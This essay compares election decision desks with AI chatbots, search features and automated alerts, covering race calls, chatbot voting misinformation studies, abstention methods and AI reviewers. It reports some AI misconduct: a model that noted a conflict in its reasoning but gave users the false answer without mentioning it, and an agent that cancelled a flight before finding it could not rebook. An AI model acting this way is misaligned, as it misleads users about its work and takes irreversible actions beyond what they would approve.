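A desk can call control of the House before it has declared 218 winners by combining the probabilities in the undecided races. Suppose a party has won 205 seats and has a 70 percent chance in each of 30 others, of which it needs 13. If those races are independent, it will fall short only about once in 1,600 times, so a desk with a 99.5 percent threshold can make the call. But suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the desk's model is wrong in the same direction everywhere, so that the party's real chance in each seat is only 40 percent. The risk of a false call then rises to about 3 percent, or one in 34. The AP avoids this problem because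 its rule does not allow combining probabilities.

The early callers had good reason for confidence in 2026, because the result matched expectations. *Decision Desk HQ Calls House for Democrats* (Griffing, 2026) reports that the Cook Political Report, a forecasting newsletter, already counted 222 seats as Democratic before the vote, four more than a majority. A week later Democrats had won 255, Baker reported.

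NewsNation announced the House result almost two hours before California's polls closed at 11 p.m. Eastern time, and ABC did so 41 minutes before. ABC called the Senate at 11:32 p.m., while Alaskans were still voting in a close Senate race. These calls did not break the networks' promise to call no state before its polls close, because a call about control of a chamber does not name a winner in any state. But if the 1980 projection kept some westerners from voting, these calls could have done so too.

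The broadcasts otherwise began cautiously. Gay (2026), in *4 takeaways from Election Day media coverage*, reports that networks repeatedly used "lean" to signal that they were about to call a major race. CBS's panel had suggested this intermediate label in 2001. Gay thought the desks held back until about 9 p.m. because early Democratic leads had often faded in recent elections as more votes came in, and that they had abandoned their caution by 10 p.m.

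The decision desks also had a new kind of competitor in Kalshi, a prediction market. *Four parties and a funeral* (Crilly, 2026) reports that Kalshi called races early all evening while traditional forecasters hesitated. Kalshi's prices are only partly independent of the desks' judgments. Traders watch the same vote counts as the desks, and because Kalshi pays out on some contracts according to the networks' calls, they are betting partly on what the desks will announce.

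Trump pressured Fox again, this time over its polling. Around midnight he phoned in to the live broadcast for 23 minutes, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How we watched the midterms* (2026). He berated the network for polls that showed low approval of his presidency. Bret Baier, the anchor, told him on air that the results were close to what Fox's polls had shown (Gay). Fox's own desk was responsible for calling every statewide race and control of both chambers that night, according to Singh.

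By 4 p.m. the day after the election, the AP had called all but a handful of Senate and governor's races, according to WDBO's *Which Senate, governors races are still uncalled by The Associated Press* (2026). A week after the vote, about 300 votes separated the candidates in House races in both Minnesota and Tennessee, and Kansas had ordered a hand count of selected ballots in its race for governor (Baker). Four House races were still uncalled on 22 November, according to Political Wire's *Midterm Prediction Contest Update* (2026).

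Coverage in those weeks was about slow calls rather than withdrawn ones, and the clearest disagreement between desks was over when to call Mississippi's Senate race, which CNN did hours before the AP. Singh lists three retractions from earlier elections. The AP withdrew a call in a California House race in 2018 after the other candidate took the lead. Decision Desk HQ withdrew one in Seattle's 2025 mayoral race and another in a New Jersey Democratic primary in early 2026, where votes cast on election day moved the race away from its projection.

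### Five desks and one bad number

The most serious counting error of the 2026 midterms to come to light by early December was in the official results. Lucas County, Ohio, had to rebuild its election database because of a problem with its ballot configuration. Staff saved the results from the first two days of early voting to external storage devices and never loaded them back. The county then certified a result that left out 2,567 ballots.

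ABC News' *Ohio county discovers results from over 2,500 ballots that went uncounted* (2026) reported that Edward Schimmel, the Republican in one state House district, had appeared to win by 40 votes, a margin that triggered a recount. While checking absentee reports and preparing for the recount, workers found that ballots had gone uncounted. Those ballots put the Democrat, David Fournier, far enough ahead that the law no longer required a recount.

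The AP had not called the race. Its guidelines let it withhold a call when a state legislative margin is under 100 votes, so its caution about close races also protected it from an error it had no reason to suspect. If the margin had been 1,000 votes, every decision desk could have applied its rules correctly and still named the wrong winner.

More analysts would not have helped, because desks that share a vote count also share its errors. Suppose five desks each make a false call in one race in 200. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong about the same race is (1/200)⁵, or one in 320 billion. If instead they share a vote count that is wrong enough to reverse the result in one close race in 1,000, and no desk notices, all five are wrong together 320 million times as often.

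The table includes a more hopeful case because good analysts may notice a bad number. It also shows what a second count would add if the two counts' errors were independent and the desks made a call only when the counts agreed.

| Arrangement (invented probabilities) | Chance that bad data or separate errors mislead all five desks |
|---|---|
| Separate data and separate analysis | 1 in 320 billion |
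| One shared count, and no desk notices the error | 1 in 1,000 |
| One shared count, and each desk has an even chance of noticing | 1 in 32,000 |
| Two separate counts that must agree, and no desk notices | 1 in 1 million |

The third row is probably too generous, because it assumes the desks notice errors independently. Analysts with similar training who look at the same screen tend to notice and miss the same things. In 2000 all the networks overlooked the false Volusia figures. The last row is also too generous wherever both counts copy the same county website. Lucas County would have given the same wrong total to the AP and Decision Desk HQ.

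About 27 million people watched the 2026 results on the six largest networks (Columbia Journalism Review). All six used the AP's count, so agreement between channels is weaker evidence than it looks to viewers.

### The case for pooling

Sharing data still has advantages. Few news organisations could pay for thousands of reporters at county offices, and a second count run on a small budget might contain more errors than it caught. Finding errors in official figures also takes people who know the counties and can phone them. If five networks had each contacted Mississippi's 82 counties, as the AP did, each county's clerks would have had to answer the same question five times.

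Pooling also improves surveys. By SSRS's figures, an evenly divided sample of 2,000 voters has a margin of error of 2.9 points and one of 4,000 has a margin of 2.0, so merging two surveys of 2,000 gives each customer a more precise estimate. Pooling does not correct errors that a larger sample repeats, such as those caused by a group of voters refusing to take part. When two organisations run separate surveys with different methods, a disagreement between them can alert a desk to such errors.

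The last advantage is consistency. In 2020 the AP and Edison sometimes showed different vote totals for the same race at the same moment, which was harmless but easy to misread as a sign of cheating. David Scott of the AP defended the 2025 deal on these grounds, saying that voters who face misinformation need "one source of accurate and trusted results" (TheWrap). In an October 2026 poll that Singh cites, more than 60 percent of Americans had some confidence in news organisations to report results accurately, but only 32 percent had high confidence. Identical totals on every channel may well reassure people, but a false total would also appear on every channel.

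A desk can recover some independence without paying for a second national count. The New York Times uses the AP's calls for most contests but reviews competitive races itself with precinct-level data, according to Singh. A bad number can change the winner in a close race, and reviewers can find errors in precinct figures that they would miss in a county total, such as the one in Volusia County in 2000.

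## AI systems that already make public calls

In 2026 the AP's count also reached the public through AI products, which have no decision desk of their own. In the 2024 general election, OpenAI's ChatGPT had declined to give results. OpenAI (2024) announced that from 5 November, people who asked for them would see a message directing them to the AP, Reuters or their election board. Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026) reported in May 2026 that ChatGPT would show the AP's live vote counts in the United States and Brazil that fall.

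### Election results from a chatbot

Relaying a vote count is different from relaying a race call. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes the feature as live counts that appear after polls close, leaves certified results to election officials, and does not mention race calls. WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026) reported on the morning of the election that ChatGPT would also use the AP to call races. A chatbot that has the count for a race but no call could easily report a lead as a victory. In the hypothetical state that Trussler used to explain NBC's method, the eventual winner has 28 percent of the vote in the first update.

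Google's search engine has a separate feature that shows the AP's counts. According to Google, the feature updates roughly every minute, and its House and Senate totals include only seats that the AP has called or considers certain for one party. No analyst at Google reviews the AP's judgement, so a false AP call would appear on Google almost immediately, and a retraction would replace it about as quickly. An ordinary chatbot reply is harder to correct, because the text stays in the conversation and the reader may never ask again.

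Anthropic's Claude uses web search to find current election information. Anthropic tested two of its models on more than 600 prompts about the midterms, such as who was running, and they searched 92 and 95 percent of the time. In the remaining cases the model had only its training data, which may be months old. Even when a model searches, it can still give a wrong answer because it can pick an unreliable page.

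The best-known case of a chatbot naming winners too soon is from 2024, when the technology news site TechCrunch asked several chatbots about the presidential race while votes were still being counted. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, sometimes answered that Donald Trump had won Ohio and North Carolina before the counts there had finished. TechCrunch traced these answers partly to posts about earlier elections. Trump had won both states in 2016 and 2020, so old posts about those wins looked like new results. He won both again in 2024, but Grok's calls were still false because its evidence came from earlier elections.

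By early December 2026, no chatbot had drawn wide notice for naming a wrong winner in the midterms. This is less reassuring than it would be for a television network, because millions of people see a network's false call and its rivals report it, while a chatbot's answer goes to one person, who usually has no reason to doubt it. According to WPXI, OpenAI kept an operations centre running until all votes were counted, so its staff could have changed ChatGPT's answers if they had noticed a problem.

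### Wrong answers about how to vote

Researchers know much more about how chatbots handled questions before election day. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) described how Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude had become more willing to answer questions about the midterms. A chatbot's answer about a registration deadline or polling place is an AI call in the full sense if the chatbot gives it without qualification. Nobody checks the answer first, the voter may act on it the same day, and a voter who turns up after the deadline can't undo the mistake.

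Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) ran the largest of the studies of how AI products answer voters, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, which covered 151,872 answers about 63 closely contested races. The answers came from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's top autocomplete suggestions so that the test would resemble what people type.

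In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote were outdated or misstated a fact, and 5.9 percent could mislead a voter into, for example, missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Networks accept a risk of one false call in 200. Even the 5.9 percent rate is about twelve times that, although election offices publish the answers to these questions in advance.

Accuracy varied widely between products, which the averages don't show. About a third of Claude's answers on how to vote were wrong or out of date, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Across all questions, 5.1 percent of answers contained a clear factual error, and Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of those errors. If each of the seven products gave the same number of answers, the error rate would be about 13 percent for Claude and Copilot combined and under 2 percent for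 the other five.

In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, the researchers also asked four questions in Spanish. Of the Spanish answers on voting, 32 percent were refusals, error messages or blank, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English. Gardner said that after the election the group would ask the chatbots about winners, legal disputes and final results, which is closer to a test of race calls.

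Schaul and Duncan (2026) set a harder task in *The Washington Post* article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*. They asked six popular chatbots for a guide to the races and candidates at an address in every American county, and checked more than 3,000 of the guides. Some guides included elections that were not taking place. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026. For an address in Wyoming, Claude introduced its list with "Here's what I can confirm" and then named as Senate candidates two people who were running for state treasurer and state superintendent of schools.

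The *Post*'s most quoted number is easy to misread. In 48 percent of cases the chatbots did not say which congressional district the address was in. Of the guides that did name a district, 22 percent named the wrong one. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reported both figures correctly in the text, under a line announcing "a nearly 48-percent error rate". Combining the two figures gives a clearer picture:

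| Result | Share of all guides |
|---|---|
| No congressional district given | 48% |
| Right district | about 41% |
| Wrong district | about 11% |

For a decision desk, this would be like calling 52 of every 100 races and getting 78 percent of those calls right. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest errors, but only because they typically gave no district. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ gave the wrong district for more than one address in five. Not all the missing districts should count as abstentions, because a guide abstains only if it tells the voter that something is missing. A voter who sees a long list of races without a House race may conclude that there isn't one.

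Most of the guides included a warning that they might be wrong or a pointer to an official lookup tool. The warning often came below hundreds of words of confident detail. Jevin West, who co-founded a centre for the study of misinformation at the University of Washington, told the *Post* that disclaimers have limited effect because people do not go on to the official source. A general warning at the bottom also doesn't show which line is wrong, so each line above it still reads as unhedged.

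The *Post* traced some errors to websites written largely by AI tools. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT cited a site that put the county in the wrong district. The man who runs the site was surprised and called himself "just a guy with a laptop". Any chatbot that consulted the same page could have repeated the mistake, much as five decision desks in 2000 repeated a mistake by VNS, which did have a staff of statisticians.

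### What the developers replied

Amazon told the *Post* that it had found the cause of the errors, and it paused Alexa's ability to make voter guides. Its spokesperson added that Alexa is designed to draw on established sources such as the AP and Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics. Microsoft, which makes Copilot, was looking into the results. Google said its systems automatically check the claims in AI Mode against trusted data. AI Mode had still given the wrong district for an address in Maryland's 4th District, placing it in the 5th, and had listed a congressman who announced his retirement in January as a candidate in the 5th.

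Anthropic and OpenAI cited partnerships with Democracy Works, a non-profit that compiles voting information with state and local officials. OpenAI also said that it fixes problems when it learns of them and that ChatGPT shows its sources. SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, did not respond, and Perplexity declined to comment.

OpenAI and Amazon appeared to change how their products answered after the *Post* contacted them, so a developer can stop this kind of error within days once an outsider has found it. But the change protects only people who ask afterwards. The networks broadcast their Florida retractions to the same audience that had heard the calls. None of the replies to the *Post* mentioned contacting people who had already received a wrong guide.

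### Why the error rates disagree

Published error rates for chatbots on elections in 2026 ranged from zero to nearly 90 percent. The differences come more from the question asked, the unit counted and the definition of an error than from the chatbots.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies disinformation, found that 29 percent of chatbot answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. One model, Muse Spark, twice gave the wrong date for election day. Election procedures vary by state and often by county, as the institute notes, and can change from one election to the next. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the company Forum AI found factual errors in nearly 36 percent of answers about elections from four chatbots.

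The voting-rights group States United ran a series of smaller tests. For the first round, *AI and Elections*, it collected 497 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI search in September and October 2025. CyberScoop reported that the error rate of both fell to zero in follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026. In the same study, ChatGPT's lists of candidates in the primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9 percent of the time. These results can both be true because leaving a candidate off a list is not a false statement.

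| Study | Question | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | How to vote | A stated fact outdated or wrong | 13.9% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | How to vote | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan | Guide for one address | No district named | 48% |
| Schaul and Duncan | Guides that named a district | Wrong district | 22% |
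| ISD | General questions on voting | Incomplete, inaccurate or outdated | 29% |
| ISD | General questions on voting | Inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
| Bloomberg Government on Forum AI | Elections | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| CyberScoop on States United | Candidates for governor, ChatGPT only | Incomplete list | 88.9% |

The 13.9 percent and 48 percent figures can't be compared. The first is the share of answers that contain a wrong or outdated fact, not counting omissions. The second is the share of guides that leave something out, regardless of whether the rest is true. The tasks also differ. A deadline is the same for a whole state and appears on its official website, while a congressional district depends on the exact address, and many counties contain several districts. A voter guide also makes dozens of statements, any of which could be wrong.

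Two of the rates measure nearly the same thing. ISD found that 12 percent of answers were inaccurate or outdated, and counted all of them as potentially misleading to voters. The closest equivalent in the seven-product study is 13.9 percent, since its 5.9 percent includes only errors that its researchers judged harmful. Both studies found that roughly one answer in eight was wrong or out of date, although their headline figures of 29 and 5.9 percent differ by a factor of five.

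The number of voters who acted on such answers is also uncertain. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. Wilkins cites a Pew survey from late October in which 8 percent of voters said they had used a chatbot for this. The first question covers any use of AI, and the second only chatbots. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that people who looked up political issues with chatbots learned about as much as people who used search engines. But that finding concerns knowledge of issues, and an error about the registration deadline can keep even a well-informed person from voting.

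States United noticed that from about 2 February 2026 Google's AI search replaced many written summaries with plain lists of links, more often for election questions than for others. A list of links cannot contain a false call, but these lists also included no advice to visit the official state site, and the researchers recorded the change as a new weakness.

### False headlines on a phone

Unlike a chatbot's answer, a news alert reaches people who haven't asked a question. In late 2024 Apple introduced an iPhone feature that used AI to condense a stack of notifications into a line or two. In December its summary of BBC alerts included the false claim that Luigi Mangione, who was charged with murdering the head of an American health insurer, had shot himself. The summary appeared under the BBC's name and logo, although nobody at the BBC had written it or could withdraw it.

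Other errors looked even more like race calls. One summary of New York Times alerts said that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant. In January 2025 another said that the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship, when he had won his semi-final and the final had not started. He did win the final that night, but the summary was premature, like the networks' 2000 call for Bush. In both cases the software reported an unfinished story as finished. It takes only a few words to make this mistake, and those words are all a reader sees on the lock screen.

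The BBC complained to Apple about the summaries on 13 December 2024. Apple first said it would make clearer which text its software had written. On 16 January 2025, 34 days after the complaint, it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software, and it did the same in the public version later that month. By comparison, the false Gore call in Florida lasted about two hours. Only Apple could stop the summaries, and unlike a network, it had no rival's call or incoming vote count to expose each error. It later brought the feature back with a warning that summaries may contain mistakes.

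### Warnings with seconds to act

Earthquake warnings are public calls that must go out too quickly for a person to check them. They are automated, but a system can run on fixed rules and seismology alone, without AI. An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves followed by slower, destructive ones that travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second. Sensors near the source detect the fast waves, and software estimates the earthquake's location and strength and sends an alert ahead of the slower ones.

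Checking an earthquake alert before sending it reduces the warning people get. If an alert takes ten seconds to reach phones, the destructive waves have already travelled 35 kilometres, and everyone within that distance gets no warning. A town 100 kilometres away gets about 19 seconds. If a human reviewer added ten more seconds, the area without warning would extend to 70 kilometres, and the town would get about nine seconds.

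A false alarm also does much less harm than a wrong election call. Suppose a correct warning does twenty times as much good as a false one does harm. The formula for race calls then gives a threshold of 1 ÷ 21, or about 5 percent, compared with the networks' 99.5 percent. In practice, operators set a higher threshold because people who receive many false warnings stop taking cover.

On 5 January 2018, two modest earthquakes struck different parts of Japan at almost the same moment, and the Japan Meteorological Agency's warning system treated them as a single, much stronger one. Phones across the Tokyo region sounded an alarm for strong shaking that never came, and some trains stopped briefly. People could tell within a minute or so that the alert was wrong, whereas voters given the wrong deadline don't find out until it is too late.

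Google runs an earthquake warning system that uses the motion sensors in Android phones. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Allen et al., 2025) reports that the system had sent alerts for 1,279 events, three of which were false. Thunderstorms caused two of the false alerts, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once caused the third. That is one false alert in 426, better than the networks' one in 200. In February 2025, after the period the paper covers, a false earthquake alert woke people in Brazil, and Google switched the system off there and apologised.

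A system's record of false alerts doesn't include the earthquakes it misses. When a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Turkey in February 2023, Google's system badly underestimated it. The BBC reported in 2025 that only 469 people had received the most urgent kind of alert, though about ten million could have received one and had up to 35 seconds to find safety. A system can keep its false alert rate low by issuing few alerts, just as the chatbots that named no district avoided naming a wrong one.

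Even when there is time for a person to check an AI system's alert, the check helps only if its result reaches the people acting on the alert. On 20 October 2025, software that scans security cameras for guns flagged Taki Allen, a sixteen-year-old student at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, who was holding a crumpled bag of crisps. The district's safety team reviewed the image and cancelled the alert. The principal did not realise that it had been cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed officers handcuffed and searched the boy. In Volusia County in 2000, officials had also reached the right answer, but their correction did not reach the people who were about to act.

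### Right once and right every time

Most of these records count single answers, but a chatbot generates a new reply for each person who asks the same question. It can therefore be right when a tester asks and wrong for some of the people who ask later.

Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong registration deadline one time in five. A tester who asked once would probably see the right date and might conclude that the chatbot was reliable. If 1,000 people asked, about 200 would get a wrong date, and the other 800 would not know there was a problem. An average error rate doesn't show this pattern, because a rate of 14 percent can come from a chatbot that always gets the same one question in seven wrong or from one that gets every question wrong for one person in seven.

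A decision desk does not have this difficulty, because it makes one call for everybody.

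## Practices that AI systems can take over from decision desks

Six of a decision desk's practices look transferable to chatbots because they work as well for one user as for a whole country. They are listed in the order a desk carries them out, from deciding what would make a call wrong to admitting that a call was wrong.

### A written condition for being wrong

AP race callers must rule out every way the candidate who is behind could still win, according to PBS's *How and why the AP declares winners on election night* (2025). To do this, they have to calculate what that candidate needs, such as the 66 percent of outstanding ballots that Bob Casey needed in Pennsylvania, and then look for reasons why the candidate might get it. If they asked only who is winning, they would find plenty of evidence for the leader without making this check.

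An AI system could take the same step before any unhedged statement by writing down what would make the statement wrong, then searching for it. Suppose the draft answer is that voter registration closes on 5 October. That answer is wrong if the date comes from an earlier election or applies only to registration by mail, and a search can check both. Grok's false calls in 2024 rested partly on posts about earlier elections, the kind of error such a search would look for.

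The evidence that written conditions help comes mostly from agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. A tool sometimes completes an action but returns an error, and an agent that tries again does the same thing twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested a small program between the agent and the tool. Before allowing a second attempt, the program checks a written condition that describes what should be true if the first attempt worked. Agents became more reliable with no change to the underlying model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that reviewers need a written condition too, because an AI reviewer that receives code without a specification can only compare the code with itself.

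A model that is wrong about an answer may also be wrong about the condition the answer must meet, or may write one that is too easy to pass, which is a good reason not to let it write the condition alone. Elections produce a small number of question types, and people can write the condition for each in advance, as the AP has done for races. Even if a condition is badly written, somebody else can read it and object.

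### Abstention

"Too early to call" has a counterpart in machine learning, now called selective prediction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should refuse a case, given the penalties for refusing and for being wrong. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines a selective prediction system as a predictor that produces an answer and a selector that decides whether to give it. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Most selectors compute an uncertainty score and abstain when it exceeds a cutoff, so a stricter cutoff should lower both coverage and error.

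| Model and test | Coverage | Error among answers given |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 99% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 48% | 54% |
| Qwen-7B scored by average word probability, ARC-Challenge | 80% | 37% |
| The same, with a stricter cutoff | 0.9% | 10% |
| Qwen-7B scored by checking its own answer, ARC-Challenge | 80% | 27% |
| The same, with a stricter cutoff | 46% | 10% |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which reports results on short factual questions. Out of every 100 questions, the newer model gave 26 wrong answers and the older one 75. The newer model abstained much more often but gave only two fewer right answers. The other rows come from *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), which tested small models on science questions. With a poor uncertainty score, Qwen-7B had to refuse almost every question to bring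 its error rate down to 10 percent. With a score based on the model checking its own answer, it could answer nearly half the questions at the same error rate. The self-check helped much less on TruthfulQA, another question set. When the model answered 80 percent of those questions, the error rate fell only from 44.4 to 39.5 percent, and a different score did better.

None of these error rates is anywhere near a desk's one in 200, though the questions were hard and Qwen-7B is a small model. A simple formula shows how much abstention a target requires. If a system gets a share μ of all questions wrong and the target error rate is α, the least it must decline is:

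(μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

In October's test of seven AI products, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. To lower that rate to 0.5 percent of the answers they gave, the products together would have had to decline at least 13.5 percent of the questions. That minimum assumes they would withhold only wrong answers, but any real method of choosing which answers to withhold also withholds some right ones. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) credits the result behind this calculation to Kotte.

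Conformal prediction is a method for choosing the cutoff with a guarantee. The developer collects questions with known answers and scores how poorly each correct answer fits the model's predictions, for instance by how little probability the model gave it. Suppose there are 999 questions and the developer sets the cutoff at the 950th lowest score. If the next question is the same sort of question, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to land at any of 1,000 ranks, so it has a 95 percent chance of being at or below the cutoff. The system then lists every answer that scores at or below the cutoff, and the list includes the right one at least 95 percent of the time. In a two-candidate race, a list with one name would be a call, and a list with both would be "too close to call".

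The guarantee covers all questions, including those the system declines to answer, so a method that limits wrong answers to 5 percent of all questions can still get a quarter of its answers wrong if it answers only 20 percent of them. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) therefore aims to control the error rate among the answers the system gives, which is the rate that matters to someone relying on a call. Every version of the guarantee also assumes that new questions resemble past ones, which statisticians call exchangeability. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its cutoffs in a similar way but claims no guarantee when the questions shift. They do shift on election night, as the misleading order of the count in Baisi showed.

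It takes less work to ask the model how confident it is. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models that scored 16 to 29 percent on a hard multiple-choice test stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Stronger models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 leading models and scored them by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Two beat the human tester, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a calibrated random guesser.

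Good calibration isn't enough for a model to know when to abstain. A model that is right 70 percent of the time and always states 70 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which answers to withhold. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) separates calibration from discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A system that abstains needs discrimination to decide what to withhold, and calibration to know when it has reached 99.5 percent.

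*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess when they could abstain because benchmarks reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess always has a better expected score than an abstention, however unlikely it is to be right. Developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Nine of ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

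They propose that each question state a confidence target *t* and a penalty for mistakes of *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points, with zero for abstaining. A model then gains by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds *t*. The penalty is 1 point at 50 percent, 9 at 90 percent, and 199 at a desk's 99.5 percent, which matches the ratio of harm to benefit that the cost formula gave for race calls. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies a penalty of 4 to products that answer from a collection of documents, so answering is worthwhile only above 80 percent confidence. With that penalty, the two OpenAI models in the table would score −276 (o4-mini) and −82 (gpt-5-thinking-mini) per 100 questions, although o4-mini, the older model, is slightly more accurate.

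Changing the scores would not by itself teach a model to judge how likely it is to be right, and the change may not carry over to agents, which can do damage before they abstain. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was sound, and the other had a single flaw that should have made the agent stop, such as contradictory instructions. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs, and 13 models stayed below 50 percent. How well a model did the tasks was largely unrelated to how well it stopped when it should have. Some agents abstained too late. One cancelled a traveller's flight and reported a problem only after finding that it could not make the new booking.

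A chatbot that keeps declining to answer may lose users to one that doesn't. It can make its abstentions more useful than a bare refusal by reporting, as decision desks do, who leads and how many votes are outstanding. A chatbot could also avoid false calls by answering nothing, but the paired design gives a score of zero to an agent that always refuses.

### Checks for impossible inputs

The AP's vote-entry software checks whether incoming figures are possible. If a county reports more votes than it has registered voters, the software alerts the clerk and calls a supervisor, according to PBS's *How the AP counts the votes on election night*. A similar check at the precinct level would have stopped Volusia County's false figures in 2000.

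For an AI service, the equivalent is ordinary code between its data sources and the model. The code would reject a negative total, hold back a running total that falls, and refuse a winner whose name is not on the ballot. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 models would notice bad data unaided, by planting false answers in their web search results. The examples in the table are for a question about who the German chancellor is.

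| False answer planted in the search results | Example | How often models adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible but wrong | Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor | 68.0% |
| Invented name or absurd value | Teslan Fengrave | 36.9% |
| Answer to an unrelated question | 11 | 12.6% |

In about one run in eight, a model repeated an absurd result, such as a chancellor named 11. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, the models replaced the right answer with a plausible false result 56 percent of the time. Some models questioned the result and even stated the correct answer in their written reasoning, but gave the user the false one and rarely mentioned the conflict. Four more advanced models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, adopted plausible false results about half the time.

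In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) found the same silent failures when they fed agents faulty data, such as a value a week out of date. The best of the five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used a wrong figure, without a crash that would have alerted someone.

These checks are not enough on their own. In the table's examples, they would stop "11" but let "Olaf Scholz" through, and models adopt plausible errors most often. Lucas County's incomplete total, for example, was a possible figure. So a service also needs softer tests, such as the AP's comparison of each county with its own voting history, which flags figures that are possible but unusual. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, instructions to verify tool results reduced the adoption of errors for all three kinds of tool tested, and lowered accuracy only slightly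 when the results were correct. The hard checks are still worth having because they need little computation and almost never raise a false alarm.

### A second reviewer who can refuse

At the AP, a race caller proposes a call and an editor can reject it. The obvious equivalent for an AI system is a second model that reviews the first model's answer and can block it. The value of this check depends on how often the two models make the same mistake.

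Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 models with public weights, judging the same claims in pairs. If the two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The table applies the formula to invented error rates.

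| Each model accepts | Correlation of errors | Both accept | Errors that the second model exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of false claims | 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% | 61% |

The two positive correlations were measured from the models' internal activity. They averaged 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Choosing a reviewer from another family should therefore help a little, but in the tests it barely changed how often both models accepted a false claim. By one method, both accepted 9.8 percent of false claims within families and 8.9 percent across them. By another, the figures were 8.4 and 8.9 percent. Halving both error rates helps more, as the last row shows. In the worst case, based on the models' written verdicts, 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted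 were false.

The benefit of adding reviewers shrinks quickly when their errors are correlated. A panel of *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ is worth about *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ) independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 configurations of AI judges to check product data for online shops. Their correlation was 0.36, so the panel was worth about 2.6 votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reached a similar figure for nine judges from seven model families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average error correlation of 0.77, so the three are worth 1.2 votes. Three human forecasters with a correlation of 0.2, which is typical for people, would be worth 2.1.

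*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more similar errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer. A panel of highly capable models may therefore share mistakes, as the five networks did in 2000 when they all relied on the same data.

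Even so, one model catches many of another's mistakes. In the invented pair with a correlation of 0.36, the second model still catches more than half of the first's mistakes, and the *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its judges. The evidence a reviewer uses matters more than which company built it. AP editors know which counties report slowly, and staff can phone a clerk. An AI reviewer should likewise work from the written condition and a separate source, not from the first model's draft.

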